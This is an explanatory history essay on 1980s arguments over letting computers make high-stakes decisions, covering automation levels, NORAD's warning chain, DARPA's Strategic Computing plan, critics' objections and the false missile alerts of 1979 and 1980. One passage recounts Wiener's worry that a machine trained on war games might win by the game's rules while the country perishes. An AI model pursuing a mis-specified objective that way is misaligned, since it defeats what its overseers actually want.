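# Delegating high-stakes decisions to computers in the 1980s and the arguments for keeping humans in the loop

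## What did it mean in the 1980s for a computer to make a decision?

In the 1980s computers took part in a growing number of decisions that affected lives or large sums of money. They processed the sensor data that would warn the United States of a missile attack, guided airliners onto runways in fog and generated orders to buy and sell shares. Experimental programs recommended drugs for infections. Military planners wanted to delegate more decisions to computers, especially those that people could not make fast enough. Computer scientists, philosophers, officers and legislators argued over which decisions a machine could make and why a person should have the final say, above all over weapons. Much of the argument used a phrase from control engineering, the "human in the loop", but people did not always mean the same arrangement by it.

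The loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which repeats as each action changes the world. To decide, the program compares its measurements with conditions that a programmer wrote earlier and selects the action attached to whichever condition holds. Calling this a decision did not require believing that the machine understood anything. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985), Henry Thompson, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, counted even the household thermostat as an automatic decision-making system, since it measures the temperature and switches the furnace without human intervention. He was worried about systems with the same structure and much worse consequences.

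### Where the person sits

Landing an airliner shows how a person and a computer can divide a task. An instrument landing system transmits two radio beams from the ground, one along the centreline of the runway and one sloping up from it at about three degrees. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each beam, and a computer works out the change of pitch and bank that would bring it back. Either the pilot or the autopilot then has to move the control surfaces.

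If the computer only displays the correction and the pilot flies it, or ignores it, the computer is a decision aid. With a human in the loop, the computer can fly the aircraft, but it cannot act until the pilot approves. No pilot could approve every small movement of the elevators, so in practice the pilot approves a larger step, such as starting the descent. Under a human veto, the autopilot follows the beams down to the runway unless the pilot disconnects it. An automatic decision system lands the aircraft without waiting for anyone to approve or object.

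The middle two are easy to confuse because both have a pilot with a hand near a switch. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft lands under a veto but not with a human in the loop. A veto's usefulness also depends on how much time the pilot has, and with too little time the pilot can't use it at all. A jet on a three-degree path sinks at roughly 12 feet a second, so from a height of 100 feet the pilot has about eight seconds to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and take over.

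Engineers called the job that remained to the pilot "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defined it as a person setting the starting conditions, watching, and adjusting now and then while a computer closes the loop through its own sensors and controls. The report divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Its simplest example was a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The report also pointed out that a supervisor of a complex system cannot follow everything happening in it, and so depends on the computer for information as well as for action.

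Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already helped to produce the best-known attempt to classify these arrangements. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which came out of research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. They are paraphrased below, with the matching terms alongside.

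| Level | Who does what | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | Person decides alone |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Decision aid |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Decision aid |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Decision aid |
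| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | Human veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Automatic decision system |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Automatic decision system |
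| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report | Automatic decision system |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Automatic decision system |

For high-stakes decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because the default changes from inaction to action. The 1978 scale gives the person plenty of time to veto the action at level 6, but in the nine-level version that Sheridan (2014) offered to pilots and air traffic controllers in *Automation as alien*, the computer allows only "a restricted time for human veto".

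The scale describes systems but doesn't give a designer reasons to choose one level over another. It also assigns one number to each job, while real installations mix levels. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the main emergency safeguards when readings became extreme. The operators then took the follow-up actions, and they handled less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Operators were left this much of the work because most specialists at the time believed that people coped far better than any computer with circumstances outside the routine. This was partly because nobody could write down the equations of the plant or the criteria for a good outcome in such circumstances.

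### Expert systems

A landing computer uses physical measurements and a well-understood theory of flight. Medicine has no such theory for most of what a doctor does, so the fashionable approach in the early 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists to a narrow task. The builders interviewed a specialist, wrote a long list of if-then rules describing what the specialist seemed to be doing, tried the program on cases, and corrected the rules where the specialist disagreed with the result.

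The standard example was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism stained gram-positive, was spherical and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence (0.7) that it was a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To check whether the organism was a streptococcus, it searched for rules with that conclusion, tested their conditions one by one, and prompted the physician for any laboratory result it lacked.

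The 0.7 is a "certainty factor", a specialist's judgement of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, on a scale where 1 is certainty. It is not a frequency measured in patients. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program multiplied the second factor by the gap between the first factor and 1, then added the result to the first. If a second rule supported streptococcus at 0.4, the combined figure became 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

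MYCIN was a decision aid, since a physician still had to write the prescription. Connecting a program of this kind to the treatment itself would have taken little technical work, and that possibility was part of what made people uneasy. The rules covered only what somebody had thought to put in them. A human specialist can at least notice that a case is strange, but Alan Borning (1987) remarked in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that computer systems, including AI systems, notoriously lacked common sense and would typically give no sign that a case lay beyond their limits.

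### The nuclear warning chain

Borning, a computer scientist, considered a larger system, the long chain of sensors, computers and officers that led up to a decision on whether to fire nuclear weapons. That decision dominated the debate. As far as the public record showed, the American chain was a very large decision aid, with people at each point where something irreversible could happen. But Thompson observed that the public did not know exactly how far the automation went.

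The warning chain began with satellites, which could detect the infrared signature of a burning missile engine within seconds of launch, but computers needed minutes to turn the raw data into something usable. An intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it within 15. The radars gave officers independent evidence. Satellites detected heat and radars detected reflected radio waves, so a single fault or odd natural event was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Procedures called for this second confirmation before anyone treated an attack as real.

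The warnings came together at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the missile warning centre under 1,200 feet of granite at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Computers there sent the results to the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command near Omaha, Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. Officers at these posts watched displays that showed the computers' interpretation of the satellite's measurements, not the measurements themselves.

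If the displays showed a possible launch, the officers conferred. There were three levels of formal conference. Borning described the lowest, the Missile Display Conference, as relatively routine. A Threat Assessment Conference was more serious and brought in the senior duty officers at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon centre, who compared what each was seeing. Only the highest level, the Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president and the other most senior officials, and Borning reported that nobody had ever convened one.

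Before the president heard anything, the duty controller at the Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines, so that the planes could get away before warheads hit the runways. But the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons lay with the president and the secretary of defense or their lawful deputies and successors, as Ashton Carter, a physicist who much later became secretary of defense, explained in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). An order would go out to the missile fields, submarines and bombers as a short encrypted message called the "go code". Bombers already in the air would circle at set positions until it came, and fly home if it didn't.

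The bombers are a clear case of a human in the loop, because they would not attack unless they received an order. Carter said the military had to balance two duties: "negative control", which meant preventing anyone from firing without an order, and "positive control", which meant ensuring that forces responded reliably to a genuine order. Each safeguard against an unauthorised launch could slow an authorised one.

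Time was short even when everything worked. If the officers waited for radar confirmation at the fifteenth minute, they had about 15 minutes left to confer, reach the president, explain the situation, obtain a decision, and encode and transmit it. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast could arrive within 10 minutes of launch. Carter saw very little that anyone could do so quickly to prepare American society for an attack. But the warning let bombers and airborne command posts escape, gave the president a record of the attack's size and nature, and made possible what strategists called launch on warning, a policy of launching the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads could destroy them.

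### Older worries and new candidates

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had already described the trouble with speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people could in principle understand and criticise whatever a machine did, but warned that the criticism might come long after it was relevant. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener expected learning machines to control the button in a "push-button war". Their programmers would have to train them on war games, because there were no real nuclear wars to learn from, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961),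 a student thesis at the US Naval War College and not a statement of Navy policy, treated speed as a reason to automate. The student separated "puzzles", which have one correct answer that someone can calculate, from "difficulties", which call for judgement. Computers could take over puzzles that recurred in the same form or that people could fully anticipate months ahead. The best candidates were decisions under pressure in combat, such as assigning weapons to targets or deciding to fire in ballistic missile defence, where a program written at leisure might do better than a harried officer. The student thought a human override both feasible and desirable, but wanted to consider a time limit on it so that indecision would not cancel the gain in speed.

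By 1985 the list of decisions that computers might take over had grown well beyond the fleet. Thompson began with systems that still had a human in the loop but that engineers might soon automate fully: the control of nuclear power reactors, the experimental diagnosis and treatment of disease, and the command and control of nuclear weapons. Thompson could also imagine machines later doing work that nobody had yet mechanised, from driving buses to administering civil and criminal justice. Thompson held that no narrow system should act alone in such roles, because no test could establish its competence.

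## Why did military planners want computers to decide more?

Thompson's objection did not settle the matter for military planners, who tended to compare a program with the officer it would replace. In battle, that officer might be short of sleep, very frightened and about a minute from being hit.

One of the planners' arguments was that people had too little time to decide. A ship's radar antenna 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying three metres above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives less than 90 seconds later. Before then the crew has to notice it, make sure that it isn't a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire early enough to intercept it. Asking a senior officer and waiting for an answer could use up most of that time.

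Merging the data is hard. Suppose two radars each report ten aircraft, and someone has to match each report from the first radar with one from the second. There are 3,628,800 possible ways to pair them. A good operator can rule out nearly all of these at a glance if the aircraft are far apart and flying straight, but not when they fly close together, the reports arrive at different moments and the enemy is dropping decoys. Computers are good at keeping track of this many possibilities.

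Combat conditions also made the operators' work harder. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a Pentagon research plan that set out much of the case for automation, described crews of aircraft, tanks and ships trying to absorb more and more information amid noise, vibration and violent manoeuvres. These conditions strengthened the Naval War College student's case for writing the rules in advance.

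If a captain insists on approving every shot, some missiles will hit the ship while the crew waits for an answer. The resulting deaths are a reason against requiring approval, just as mistaken shots are a reason against automation. Planners also expected delegation to free commanders to exercise judgement. DARPA argued that if machines took over complex routine work, people would have more attention to spare "to define objectives and to render judgments". These arguments are strong when the programmer has foreseen the situation. Planners knew that battles often produced situations nobody had foreseen, and they thought artificial intelligence could help with those too.

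### DARPA's plan of October 1983

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had funded much of the early growth of American computer science, and its plan of 28 October 1983 proposed spending about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". Faster and longer-ranged weapons were speeding up battles, and the United States relied on smarter weapons to hold off larger forces. But DARPA admitted that existing computers coped badly with surprise, citing a radar in a recent war.

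Designers built this radar to lock on to aircraft automatically and keep tracking them despite evasive turns and decoys. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four. People in the field diagnosed the fault, and the fix was logically simple, but they could not program it themselves. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash effort.

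DARPA proposed better software, especially expert systems like MYCIN. Such a program keeps its rules separate from the code that applies them, so specialists could in principle add a rule for the new tactic without rebuilding the rest. DARPA also expected the program to explain how it had reached a recommendation. Both features would have been improvements, but someone would still have had to notice the new tactic, understand why it worked and state the right rule. The expert system would have sped up only the work after that. The radar example therefore supports keeping alert people nearby at least as well as it supports automation.

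The plan had three demonstration projects, and each left something different to the person in charge. The first was an autonomous land vehicle. DARPA's example was a robot scout that could travel up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A person would give it a destination and a mission, and it would plan its route from digital maps, steer around obstacles, identify targets and report what it found. DARPA listed resupply and weapons delivery among the other possible missions, and imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could attack as well as scout.

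The scout needed computers far more powerful than any that existed. DARPA estimated that navigation would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would take between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could then execute 30 to 40 million. The scout's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and run on less than a kilowatt.

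The pilot's associate would help a fighter pilot who had too many switches to operate and too many messages to follow. It would watch for the first signs of mechanical failure, keep track of threats and talk with the pilot. DARPA described it as "not replacing but complementing the pilot". Most of it was therefore a decision aid, but the pilot could also authorise some actions before the flight, which the computer would then take without further approval. For example, it might readjust the controls if combat damaged a wing.

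The third project, battle management for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, came closest to the decisions that worried the critics. The system would display the forces on both sides, rank what the enemy might be trying to do, propose courses of action, run a very fast simulation of each and explain to the commander how the outcomes compared. It would write the operation plan, distribute it and check events against the simulation only "once the commander selects a course of action." The commander would still make the final choice, but from options the computer had generated and with its predictions of their results.

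DARPA expected less human involvement than this in some cases. It thought defence against nuclear missiles, which was not one of the three projects, would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems because of the speed of reaction needed. But it conceded that the factors affecting those decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. It also recorded that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do in the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly.

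### Selling the programme

Little of the early money went to the three projects. DARPA budgeted $6 million out of $50 million for military applications in the first year, and $27 million out of $150 million in the third. Most of the rest was for chips, computers, general AI software and research equipment.

In *Strategic Computing*, the historians Roland and Shiman (2002) traced this mismatch to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to advance the whole field and let the uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought that generals and members of Congress would not pay for anything so abstract, and insisted on products they could picture. Cooper also used American anxiety about Japan, which had announced its "Fifth Generation" computer project in 1981. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper recalled, although he and Kahn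 had visited Japan and come back convinced that Japan was far behind. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

DARPA proposed machines that could help fight a battle partly because they were easier to sell than faster chips. Roland and Shiman thought that neither Kahn nor Cooper had listened very carefully to what the armed services wanted. But the Army had its own interest in such machines. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) described a study the Army commissioned in 1981, which suggested 100 uses for AI and robots in combat and combat support. The Army's users said they needed robotic vehicles, but its laboratories replied that the technology was not ready.

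### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Pentagon also asked outside experts which uses should come first. A Defense Science Board task force wrote *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) under Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had helped create one of the first expert systems. The task force approved of DARPA's three projects and added four more areas: simulating wars, electronic warfare, logistics and ballistic missile defence. It advised DARPA to develop as many applications as its funds allowed, provided that users in the services actively supported them. It also wanted expert systems that could read text and revise their own knowledge without a human reader constantly present.

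The task force acknowledged that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, whereas a battlefield system might need 10,000 rules and have to respond in one second when the matter was "life or death". The Defense Science Board warned that collecting the rules could cost more than the hardware and everything else combined, because the builders had to understand the human behaviour they wanted to imitate.

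Its members disagreed about how soon any of this would work and how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat. Some worried that optimistic forecasts would distort what the military bought over the next decade. Roland and Shiman singled out two dissenters with long experience of large computer projects. Robert Everett had played a key role in SAGE, the computerised air defence network of the 1950s, and Frederick Brooks had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers. Everett thought the military needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than computing power. Brooks feared that able young scientists would spend years on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers instead, which the commercial market was already improving.

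### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Everett and Brooks doubted the schedule and the choice of projects, but a group of computer scientists in California had a more basic objection. In October 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had started an electronic discussion list about the danger of nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE early in his career. Finn and DuPont (2020) recount in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that people from Stanford University and nearby companies joined in, and that in the summer of 1982 they took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). They modelled the organisation on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had shown how members of a profession could use their expertise to oppose nuclear war. CPSR became a registered non-profit in March 1983, two weeks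 before Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative.

In its founding statement, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) deplored the use of its members' skills for weapons that contributed "less to our security than to our common peril". But the members disagreed over how to argue in public. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at PARC, often led discussions of whether to call the military use of computers wrong or to show that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical argument. That kind of argument loses force if the technology improves, but it let members speak as experts and could persuade people who had no moral objection to the weapons. At its height, in 1988 and 1989, CPSR had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

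Ornstein, Smith and Suchman applied this approach to DARPA's plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) carried their assessment. They mainly accused DARPA of offering AI as a cure for uncertainty in battle. DARPA had observed that rigid programs fail in unexpected situations, and it proposed to solve this with more intelligent ones. In a passage that Finn and DuPont quoted, the critics answered that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this a fundamental limit on the systems' reliability, and therefore opposed using them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

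DARPA's own radar illustrates the objection. An engineer can add a rule that lets the radar follow aircraft that split in four directions, but the next enemy will try something else. Adding rules reduces the number of situations that can defeat the system, but nobody can list the ones that remain, and the enemy has good reason to look for them. A person may also fail in those situations, but can at least stop trusting the display, as the people in the field evidently did when they worked out what was wrong with the radar. The objection is much weaker against a program that reports a stuck valve to a pilot, because the pilot can check the valve and a mistake need not be disastrous.

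CPSR's members also objected to where the research might lead. They asked how long it would be before someone turned an unmanned scout into a robot tank, who would program its rules of engagement, and whether it could recognise women and children in its path. According to Roland and Shiman, the critics believed that even researchers who took the money to design chips or study theories of thinking would in the end be contributing to autonomous weapons.

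Jon Jacky, another critic, wrote about DARPA's relationship with researchers in a chapter on the programme for the 1987 book *Computers in Battle*. According to his later summary in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the chapter explained how DARPA had helped to launch American computer science and described the tensions that arose when a "formerly benevolent" sponsor of general research became "militant and politicized". People who had built their careers on DARPA's money now had to decide whether to accept its new conditions.

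### How the programme's supporters replied

According to a news report by Schwartz, Pentagon officials explaining the rise in the programme's funding from $50 million to $95 million told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. They also said that future conflicts would be "wars by computer", which the side with the better technology would win. This prediction was a reason to build the machines quickly, but it did not cover what the human collaborator would do when the computer encountered something new.

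Cooper became so irritated when senators questioned him about missile defence, which would leave the least time for a decision, that CPSR's members concluded they did not want Strategic Computing in his hands either. Some of them also suspected, largely mistakenly, that the programme was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Roland and Shiman found that Cooper privately doubted the missile shield would work and moved as much of DARPA's missile defence research as he could to the separate office in charge of the shield.

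Many computer scientists supported the programme or at least took part in it. Mark Stefik, who worked at PARC like the founders of CPSR, judged it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and in places badly defined, "but basically sound" in *Strategic computing at DARPA* in July 1985. Finn and DuPont wrote that supporters saw a chance to change computer science for generations, and that this was exactly what CPSR feared. Others thought the claims were exaggerated but regarded that as DARPA's problem. One participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money".

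Jacky accused the Defense Department's advocates of bluster and the computer scientists of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". That seems too harsh on those who believed in the research. Most of the budget did go to chips, computers and software that would be useful even if no one ever built a robot scout. Their usefulness was a reason to fund the research, but it didn't answer Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's question of whether anyone should rely on the resulting systems when a mistake could be catastrophic.

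### What the three projects achieved

The land vehicle had a timetable of yearly demonstrations, which Leighty and Lane set out in 1985.

| Year | Planned task | Distance | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Follow a paved road with no obstacles | 2 km | 10 km/h |
| 1986 | Avoid small fixed obstacles on a road | 5 km | 20 km/h |
| 1987 | Plan and drive a route across open desert | 5 km | 5 km/h |
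| 1988 | Find its way through a road network by landmarks | 20 km | 20 km/h |
| 1989 | Cross desert with obstacles, replanning when blocked | 20 km | 10 km/h |
| 1990 | Cross woodland, and travel on paved and unpaved roads | 20 km and 50 km | 50 km/h on roads |

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract in August 1984, and by the following May its eight-wheeled vehicle had followed one kilometre of road at 5 kilometres an hour. By the end of 1985 it could travel five kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour. But the computer took 1.75 seconds to process each camera image, so at that speed the vehicle moved almost five metres between images. The processor was already close to its limit and could not analyse the camera image and the laser scanner's measurements at the same time. A human test conductor entered the plan for each run and had a dead man's switch to stop the vehicle if it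 went out of control.

DARPA cancelled the later demonstrations, and the vehicle never attempted the journey planned for 1990. Roland and Shiman titled one part of their history "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", perhaps because a team that has to show a longer or harder drive every year has little time to start again with a better vision system.

The pilot's associate got as far as a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, early studies divided the job among five expert systems, which would handle mission planning, the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million for an air combat version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for a ground attack version. The companies agreed to pay half the development costs because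 they hoped to win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

In March 1988 Lockheed's version of the associate dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The developers had expected it to be slow at this stage and were counting on faster computers to close the gap. A second demonstration in November 1989 handled less perfect sensor data, and the Air Force began to prepare the system for more realistic combat conditions. But by about 1991 it was clear that the associate would never enter service. The Good Science Project judged much of the component technology strong, and thought some lessons about making several expert systems work together helped later projects.

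Battle management split into narrower tools and never became the single adviser that DARPA had described in 1983. Roland and Shiman listed separate expert systems for assessing the capabilities the fleet needed, simulating a campaign, generating and evaluating strategies, and producing operation plans. By 1986 a language program with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words was ready for testing with them. The Navy tried early versions of the tools at its Pacific Fleet headquarters, where the planning staff used them as decision aids.

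The larger programme had no clear ending, but merged after about 1990 into a government-wide effort to build supercomputers and networks, which had little to do with machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman credited it with significant technical successes but concluded that it never achieved machine intelligence. *Computer technology*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, said it was misleading to call the programme a failure. The programme's record supports Everett and Brooks, who had doubted that the applications were within reach. It is weaker evidence for CPSR, because the land vehicle and the pilot's associate were never used in a real battle, where an enemy could have surprised them.

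By 2026 computing power is no longer the obstacle. An ordinary phone can recognise speech and exceed the 10 billion instructions a second that DARPA wanted for the carrier system. Uncertainty is still debated. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that may not exist in war, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict still tend to frustrate ambitious military automation.

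## What did the false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 show?

Unlike most of the machines DARPA's critics were arguing about, NORAD's warning computers were already in use. In 1979 and 1980 they gave several false warnings of Soviet attacks. No one fired any weapons in response, which Pentagon officials cited as proof that people were in charge of the computers. Critics asked what the same people would have done during a crisis.

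Minor false alarms were routine. A satellite sensitive enough to catch every missile launch also picks up other sources of infrared radiation, and someone has to tell them apart. After the alarms of June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. It found that only four events in 1979 and 1980 had reached the next level, the Threat Assessment Conference. One was a real Soviet launch during a training exercise, and the other three were false alarms.

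The first false warning came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning the Pentagon centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the radar data indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

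### The test attack of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, the screens at Cheyenne Mountain showed a full-scale attack. NORAD had been testing its new computer system without separating the tests from the live equipment, and a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the operational displays. The system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers had intended. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

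Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum filed at the White House with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false. But the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that it did not match NORAD's data. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. By Brown's account, a Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

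Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post, the aircraft from which he was supposed to direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. But the New York Times reported at the time that missile bases had gone on "low level alert", and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeated that report.

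NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff in March that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault in the machine that generated the simulated attack. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD didn't need to know the cause to choose a remedy. It had already asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the alarm, it got a test centre outside the mountain. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, put the cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

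The Archive also assigned this date to a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, called again to report 2,200, and called a third time to say it was a false alarm, a minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The date is doubtful because the hour and the numbers look more like those of the alarm of 3 June 1980.

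### The 46-cent chip

That alarm began in the communications equipment. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to fail and changed some of the zeros to 2s, so a count of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200.

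Engineers had standard ways to catch this kind of error. In one, the sending computer calculates a check number from the contents of the message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Borning found that NORAD's messages used none of the standard methods, and GAO also blamed insufficient checks on outgoing warnings. Officers at NORAD also could not see what the other posts were receiving. Their own displays got the sensor data by another route, so they showed no attack while screens at the other posts showed many incoming missiles.

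The fault first appeared on 28 May. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the Strategic Air Command's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, a display at the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The incident was over before anyone acted, and NORAD's engineers started looking for the cause.

Six days later it lasted half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared the surviving accounts in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The accounts differ on some details, and the times below follow Podvig's reconstruction.

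| 3 June 1980, Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 am | The Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds. Its officers call NORAD, which has detected no launches |
| 2:27 | The duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 2:29 | The display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
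| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
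| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off from Hawaii |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and the Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

The alert was shorter in the public account. Borning, writing in 1987 without the declassified records, believed that the officers had cancelled it after three minutes and 12 seconds. But he knew that about 100 B-52 crews had received the order to start their engines, that missile crews on land had gone to a higher state of alert, and that submarines had received word. Near Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed to Brown. The plane stopped there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

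Air Force personnel told the senators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. The numbers changed in a way they would not in a real attack, and different posts were shown different attacks. One display showed that 220 missiles had already hit the country, which the officers could tell was false.

It is harder to explain why the incident then went on for so long. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thought this explanation "way too generous". NORAD had by then denied an attack three times, and it had to do so a fourth time before the conference would close. The conference also set off further precautions. According to the senators, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after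 NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

The Strategic Air Command's duty controller also had little to decide. His instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, and he did so within two minutes. A human was in the loop, since no engine started until a person gave the order, but that person was following a rule. The rule was defensible because the bombers would have little time to escape an attack and crews could shut the engines down again. After June, the command required the controller, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

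The false warning recurred on 6 June. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June arrangement, hoping to reproduce the error, and had added a program to catch it. The error recurred, but the program failed to stop it. The Strategic Air Command received a warning of 2,000 intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon received a warning of six. Two minutes later, the Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to run to their aircraft, even as NORAD was looking for this fault. According to the clock times in NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, the command centre rejected the warning three and a half minutes after it appeared, and the conference ended half a minute later. The bomber alert lasted another 13 minutes.

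NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack, and installed a display showing what the other posts were receiving. The faulty chip never fully explained the false warnings. As Podvig pointed out, a fault that writes 2s does not account for the false warnings of six missiles on 6 June or 9,000 on 28 May. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

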